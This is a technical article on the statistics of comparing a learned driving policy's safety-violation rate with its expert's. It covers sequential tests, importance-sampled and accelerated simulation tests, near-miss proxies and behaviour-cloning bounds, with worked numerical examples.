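The evaluator stops when *X* reaches 1 divided by the permitted error rate, which is 20 for a 5% rate. The software sets $\xi$, between 0 and 1, using only earlier results. If a violation counts as 1 and $\xi$ stays at 0.5, each pair in which only the learner commits a violation multiplies *X* by 1.5, and each pair in which only the expert does halves it. Eight learner-only violations in a row would then be enough to conclude that the learner's violation rate is higher. Pairs with equal results have no effect,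 as in McNemar's test.

Graded results can reduce the number of runs needed to reach a decision. On five simulated robot tasks, fixed tests took 2,000 runs in total and STEP took 1,280, while giving partial credit for completed steps reduced the total to 598. In driving, the equivalent would be safety margins such as the closest distance to another car.

However, N-SCORE compares average margins, and a better average does not guarantee fewer violations. For example, a learner that stays two metres clear in 99% of runs and crashes in the rest has an average clearance of 1.98 metres, more than an expert that always stays 1.9 metres clear. When violations are rare, comparing margins may take fewer runs but not show which policy has fewer violations.

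An engineer comparing several learners also has to divide the permitted error among many pairs. Five policies make ten pairs, so if 5% is divided equally, each pair gets 0.5%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to rank several policies. Once it has settled one pair, it passes that pair's share of the permitted error to the others, which then need less evidence. It also directs more runs to the policies that are harder to separate. Badithela and colleagues report that it needs up to 50% fewer robot trials than existing methods with the same guarantee. Like STEP and N-SCORE, AnyRank assumes independent trials, so it does not solve the problem of related runs.

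### The cost of five million runs

Simulation can supply a very large number of runs if each takes little computation. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested a rule-based driving program in simulated highway traffic. It drove five million runs of 400 metres each, about 1.2 million miles, and had 276 accidents, or 5.5 per 100,000 runs (95% interval about 4.9 to 6.2). The experiments took around four hours on 1,300 processor cores.

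If a second policy were tested for as long, this many accidents would be enough to detect a difference of about a quarter between the two accident rates. But the interval covers only the randomness of the runs. The researchers also tested the program for five million runs in SUMO, whose simulated drivers follow rules designed to avoid accidents, and recorded none. By the rule of three, the upper limit for that rate is 0.06 per 100,000 runs, about 90 times lower than the rate in the other simulation. More runs in SUMO would only have narrowed the interval around the SUMO rate.

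The program also crashed far more often than people do. Chen and colleagues used a human rate of two crashes per million miles, and at that rate five million runs would contain only two or three crashes. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 47 million runs per policy, or roughly three days to run both policies on the same 1,300 cores. Showing that the two policies' crash rates match to within half the human rate would take about 138 million runs per policy and more than nine days.

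Those figures assume a driving program that reads other cars' positions directly from the simulator. If rendering camera images and running a large neural network made each run 100 times slower, nine days would become two and a half years. Testing on real roads takes even longer. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies (2026)* cites Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that demonstrating reliability by road driving alone is impractical, and much of the research since then has oversampled dangerous scenarios and corrected the estimates afterwards.

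## Estimating rare violation rates without waiting for them

Importance sampling is the standard way to oversample dangerous scenarios and correct for it. An engineer runs the dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur on real roads, then scales down each violation by how much its scenario was overrepresented. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that, without oversampling, measuring a violation rate of one in a million to within a relative error of 1% takes ten billion runs.

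### Weighting each run

Suppose that scenario *x* has probability *p(x)* in real traffic and *q(x)* in the test. If $Y_i$ equals 1 when run *i* violates the property and 0 otherwise, the estimated violation rate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,Y_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose cut-ins make up 1% of real scenarios, and the learner crashes in 10% of cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 runs in natural traffic would contain about one crash. If half of the test runs are cut-ins, 1,000 runs contain about 50 crashes. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. This test needs about 1/53 as many runs as natural traffic for the same precision.

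The other scenarios have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A single crash in one of them would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, twice as much as all 50 cut-in crashes combined. Oversampling therefore helps only if the extra runs go to the scenarios where the learner crashes.

### When the expert fails somewhere else

The learner and the expert may crash in different scenarios. Suppose the expert handles cut-ins perfectly but crashes in 10% of left turns across traffic, which also make up 1% of real scenarios. Both drivers then have a crash rate of 0.1%, so the gap between their rates is zero. The table compares natural traffic, a test built around the learner's failures, and a mixture built around both drivers' failures.

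| | Natural traffic | Learner's failures | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| Share of left turns | 1% | 0.1% | 45% |
| Share of other scenarios | 98% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Learner's unweighted crash rate | 0.1% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Expert's unweighted crash rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| Weight of a learner crash | 1 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Weight of an expert crash | 1 | 10 | 0.022 |
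| Runs needed for the learner's rate | 10,000 | 100 | 210 |
| Runs needed for the expert's rate | 10,000 | 100,000 | 210 |

(The last two rows give the runs needed to match the precision of 10,000 runs in natural traffic.)

In the test built around the learner's failures, the learner appears to crash 900 times as often as the expert. Weighting removes this bias on average but leaves the expert's rate very uncertain. In about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 runs, the expert would never crash, so its estimated rate would be zero. In most of the others it would crash once, and because that crash has a weight of 10, the estimate would be 1%, ten times the true rate. If the test contained no left turns, weighting could not recover the expert's crashes, so the test must give some probability to every scenario in which either driver could violate the property.

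The mixture solves this at a modest cost. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) describes the general technique, multiple importance sampling, which draws runs from several distributions. With half of the runs from a set built around the learner's failures and half from one built around the expert's, the weight of any run is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12 q_L(x)+\tfrac12 q_E(x)}$$

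whichever set it came from. Each driver's rate then takes about twice as many runs as it would in a set built for that driver alone, but far fewer than in natural traffic.

Engineers should also check the weights. Averaged over all runs, they should be close to 1, but this check is weak. A test built around the learner's failures that happened to include no left turns would still have an average weight of about 0.99, because left turns are only 1% of traffic. A better check uses only the runs with a violation, separately for each driver, and calculates their effective number:

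$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If nine crashes each have a weight of 0.01 and the tenth has a weight of 1, the effective number of crashes is about 1.2. The estimate depends almost entirely on one crash, so the engineer needs more runs of that kind.

Mixing in some natural traffic limits how large a weight can get. If half of all runs are entirely natural, no weight can exceed 2. But *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* warns that a limit on each moment's weight does not limit the product over a whole run. If the software instead mixes half and half at every moment, ten adjusted moments can produce a weight of up to 1,024 ($2^{10}$).

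### Accelerated tests in simulated traffic

Real traffic has too many moving parts for an engineer to list scenario types and their probabilities. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, adjust the surrounding cars' behaviour during each run instead. Their simulated highway drivers choose one of 33 actions every second, with probabilities taken from recorded driving in Michigan. At each moment, the software looks for the car most likely to cause a crash with the vehicle under test. If it finds one, it replaces that car's natural probabilities *P(u)* with

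$$q(u)=\varepsilon P(u)+(1-\varepsilon)\frac{P(u)\,C(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(u')\,C(u')}$$

Here *C(u)* is the predicted chance that action *u* leads to a crash. Suppose cutting in is the only dangerous action and has a natural probability of 0.001. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the car cuts in about half the time. A cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.002, and any other action multiplies it by 2.

Adjusting every action would make the weights vary enormously, so Feng and colleagues change as few as possible. They altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of the manoeuvres of nearby cars. They tested two driving programs in runs of 400 metres, until the margin of error was 30% of the estimated accident rate:

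| | Rule-based program | Program trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per accident | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Runs needed, natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed, adjusted traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the adjusted tests ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the average run counts implied speed-ups of roughly 240 to 390 times for the rule-based program and 15,000 to 62,000 times for the trained one. When crashes are weighted, it is also risky to stop once the margin of error looks small enough, since it can look small only because no heavily weighted crash has happened yet.

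The weighted accident rates agreed with those from natural traffic, both overall and for each of five crash types. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but the comparison is imprecise. At the reported rates, the natural-traffic tests would have reached the required precision after only 21 to 23 accidents, so a 25% difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

The trained program crashed in 4.6% of the 23,200 adjusted runs, about 285,000 times its natural rate. These roughly 1,070 crashes gave no more precision than about 23 crashes in natural traffic, because their weights differed so much. The raw number of crashes in an accelerated test is therefore a poor measure of the estimate's precision.

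The predicted crash chances come from a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the vehicle under test. One surrogate may not suit both the learned policy and its expert. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate more cautious than the vehicle under test, and the estimate did not reach the true crash rate. They suggest the surrogate may have missed some of the scenarios in which the vehicle crashes. An equal mixture of normal, aggressive and cautious surrogates gave the correct rate for all three vehicles they tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer runs than testing in natural traffic.

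Tuning the mixture to each vehicle raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46 times. When the vehicle was identical to one of the surrogates, tuning gave that surrogate 95% of the mixture. In a comparison with an expert, this would again tailor the test to one driver. The engineer should instead tune the mixture so that it estimates the difference between the two drivers' violation rates precisely, which requires keeping enough runs for both drivers.

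A correction after the test can recover some of the precision lost by using a mixture. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a method based on the known probability of each run under each surrogate's test. If, by chance, some kinds of run came up more often than expected, the method adjusts the crash estimate accordingly. In its basic form, with the best possible adjustment, runs split equally between two sets give an estimate at least as precise as half as many runs from the better set alone. A poorly chosen set therefore wastes at most half of the runs. The version for long scenarios has a less neat guarantee, but it sped up the researchers' tests by about another factor of ten.

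### The 2025 test in a simulated town

The test of Autoware.Universe by Liu and colleagues applies the same idea to a town with intersections and roundabouts. In the May 2025 version, the test multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a cap of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. A dangerous mistake with a natural probability of one in 100,000 happens 3% of the time at an intersection, with a weight of 1/3,000. At a roundabout, the cap keeps it to 1% of the time, with a weight of 1/1,000. The smaller cap prevents roundabout crashes, which are less than a tenth of real collisions, from dominating the test.

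The researchers ran about 3,500 laps in 936 hours on several 36-core cloud machines to get their estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. They cite earlier work for the claim that the method is faster by orders of magnitude and do not report a matching test in unadjusted traffic. Such a test would have been feasible because, at the estimated rate, this vehicle would crash about once every 330 miles and reach 20 crashes in less than 7,000 miles. A vehicle as safe as the average human driver would need almost 7 million miles to reach 20 crashes, so a faster method would matter much more there. Because this vehicle crashes far more often than that, the result does not show how accurate the method is at human crash rates.

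Liu and colleagues also excluded laps in which the simulation or the driving system behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. This is reasonable if the simulator is at fault. But if a learner gets stuck more often than its expert in difficult traffic, excluding those laps removes some of the learner's hardest scenarios and could make it look safer.

### Why a list of failures gives no rate

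Alongside the crash-rate test, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware.Universe a driving exam with 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They chose test cases to cover each scenario's range of speeds and distances, with more cases where avoiding a crash takes harder braking. Autoware.Universe passed every case in six scenarios but failed 224 of the 723 cases overall, or 31%.

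That 31% is not an estimate of how often the vehicle would crash on any road. Removing some easy cases would raise the figure without any change to the vehicle. Liu and colleagues say in their 2026 methodology paper that the exam is meant to certify, with a stated level of confidence, that a vehicle can handle a scenario, not to estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator behind the crash-rate test, also warns that predefined scenarios do not follow the frequencies of natural driving.

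Automated searches for failures, such as SGDA's, choose each scenario based on earlier results, so nobody knows the probability *q(x)* of reaching a particular scenario. Without it, an engineer cannot calculate a weight. Comparing the number of failures found for each driver doesn't help either, because a search might find 200 crashes for the learner that are all small variations on one cut-in, and five unrelated crashes for the expert.

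Searches are still useful for deciding where to sample. An engineer can search for each driver's failures separately, build one scenario distribution from each set of results, and fix both distributions before sampling again. New runs drawn from their mixture then have known probabilities. The estimate should use only these new runs, because the search runs have no valid weights.

### Near-misses in place of crashes

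Near-misses are common enough to count without oversampling. If every crash also counts as a near-miss, then

$$V_{\text{crash}}=V_{\text{near}}\times c$$

where *c* is the share of near-misses that end in a crash. Suppose that an expert and a learner both come within 1.5 seconds of a collision in 1% of runs. If one in 10,000 of the expert's near-misses ends in a crash and one in 1,000 of the learner's does, their crash rates are one in a million and one in 100,000. Equal near-miss rates would hide a tenfold difference.

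Near-misses can stand in for crashes when *c* is similar for both drivers. This is plausible for two versions of one policy that brake in the same way. It is less plausible for a human and a learner, since both may follow closely while only the human anticipates problems by watching the road several cars ahead.

Margins can even rank drivers in the wrong order, as they did with Feng and colleagues' two programs. In natural traffic, the trained program kept smaller gaps to other cars and had shorter times to collision than the rule-based one, and the researchers describe it as more aggressive. Yet it drove three times as far per accident. An engineer who compared only the margins would have picked the program that crashes more, though one pair of programs can't establish how common such reversals are.

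Good margins in one scenario also may not predict good margins in a similar one. Autoware.Universe avoided the pedestrian in all 50 crosswalk cases, with an average closest distance of 3.5 metres. When the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, it failed 26 of 33 cases. Liu and colleagues calculated average margins only for scenarios that the vehicle passed, so those averages leave out its worst driving.

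Another approach is to fit a curve to the recorded margins and extend it to zero, where a crash happens. The estimated crash rate then depends on the shape assumed for the curve beyond the data. For Chen and colleagues' simulated highway drivers, that assumption determined whether the fit predicted any crashes.

It is safer to use near-misses only as a guide to where crashes might happen. An engineer can oversample the scenarios in which either driver had a close call, then count crashes, weighting each one to correct for the oversampling. This speeds up the test without assuming that the two drivers' near-misses are equally likely to turn into crashes. Close passes can also be treated as a separate safety property. Liu and colleagues assess margins separately from collisions, partly because frequent near-misses make other road users hesitate.

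### What imitation theory guarantees

Theory offers a limit on the learner's violation rate without counting violations at all, based on how closely the learner copies the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

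Minimising this sum selects the policy most likely to have produced the *n* recorded drives. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert itself. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$H^2\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *H* is the Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole drives. (Foster and colleagues define the squared distance without the factor of one half used for NeuralNDE, so their formula has an extra 2 on the right.) The number of steps in a drive does not appear, unlike in Ross and colleagues' quadratic limit. If the same network makes every decision, longer drives need not weaken the guarantee.

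A short derivation turns this into a limit on violation rates. Sorting all drives into two groups, those that violate a property and those that satisfy it, cannot increase the Hellinger distance. Therefore

$$H^2\ge\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{V_L}-\sqrt{V_E}\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{1-V_L}-\sqrt{1-V_E}\right)^2$$

and dropping the last term, which is never negative, leaves

$$\left|\sqrt{V_L}-\sqrt{V_E}\right|\le\sqrt2\,H$$

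With $H^2 = 0.0001$, which would be a very close copy, the learner's rate must lie in these ranges:

| Expert's violation rate | Learner's violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8–21.3% |
| 1% | 0.74–1.30% |
| 0.1% | 0.03–0.21% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0–0.023% |

The guarantee is useful for hard braking that happens in a fifth of runs. For a one-in-a-million crash, it allows the learner to crash in up to 2.3 of every 10,000 runs, about 230 times as often as the expert. It also allows a learner that never crashes, so it cannot show whether the learner has reproduced the expert's crashes. Foster and colleagues' own bound for experts with some randomness has a similar limitation. One part shrinks as violations become rarer, but another depends on $H^2$ and remains even if the expert never violates the property.

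More data would narrow the range, but the amount needed is impractical. Guaranteeing that the learner at most doubles a one-in-a-million rate requires $H^2$ below about $8.6\times10^{-8}$. With $\delta$ = 5%, the formula requires 43 million expert drives even if training only chooses between two policies. For a tiny network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each, it requires about 1.3 trillion. Detecting a doubling directly takes about 24 million runs per policy by the ordinary sample-size formula. The theoretical limit covers the worst case, and a real learner may be much closer to its expert than that limit guarantees, but testing is needed to find out.

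The guarantee also assumes that the expert is one of the policies training could choose. This assumption is false for the CARLA students that observe less than PDM-Lite does, so even unlimited recordings would not bring their *H* to zero.
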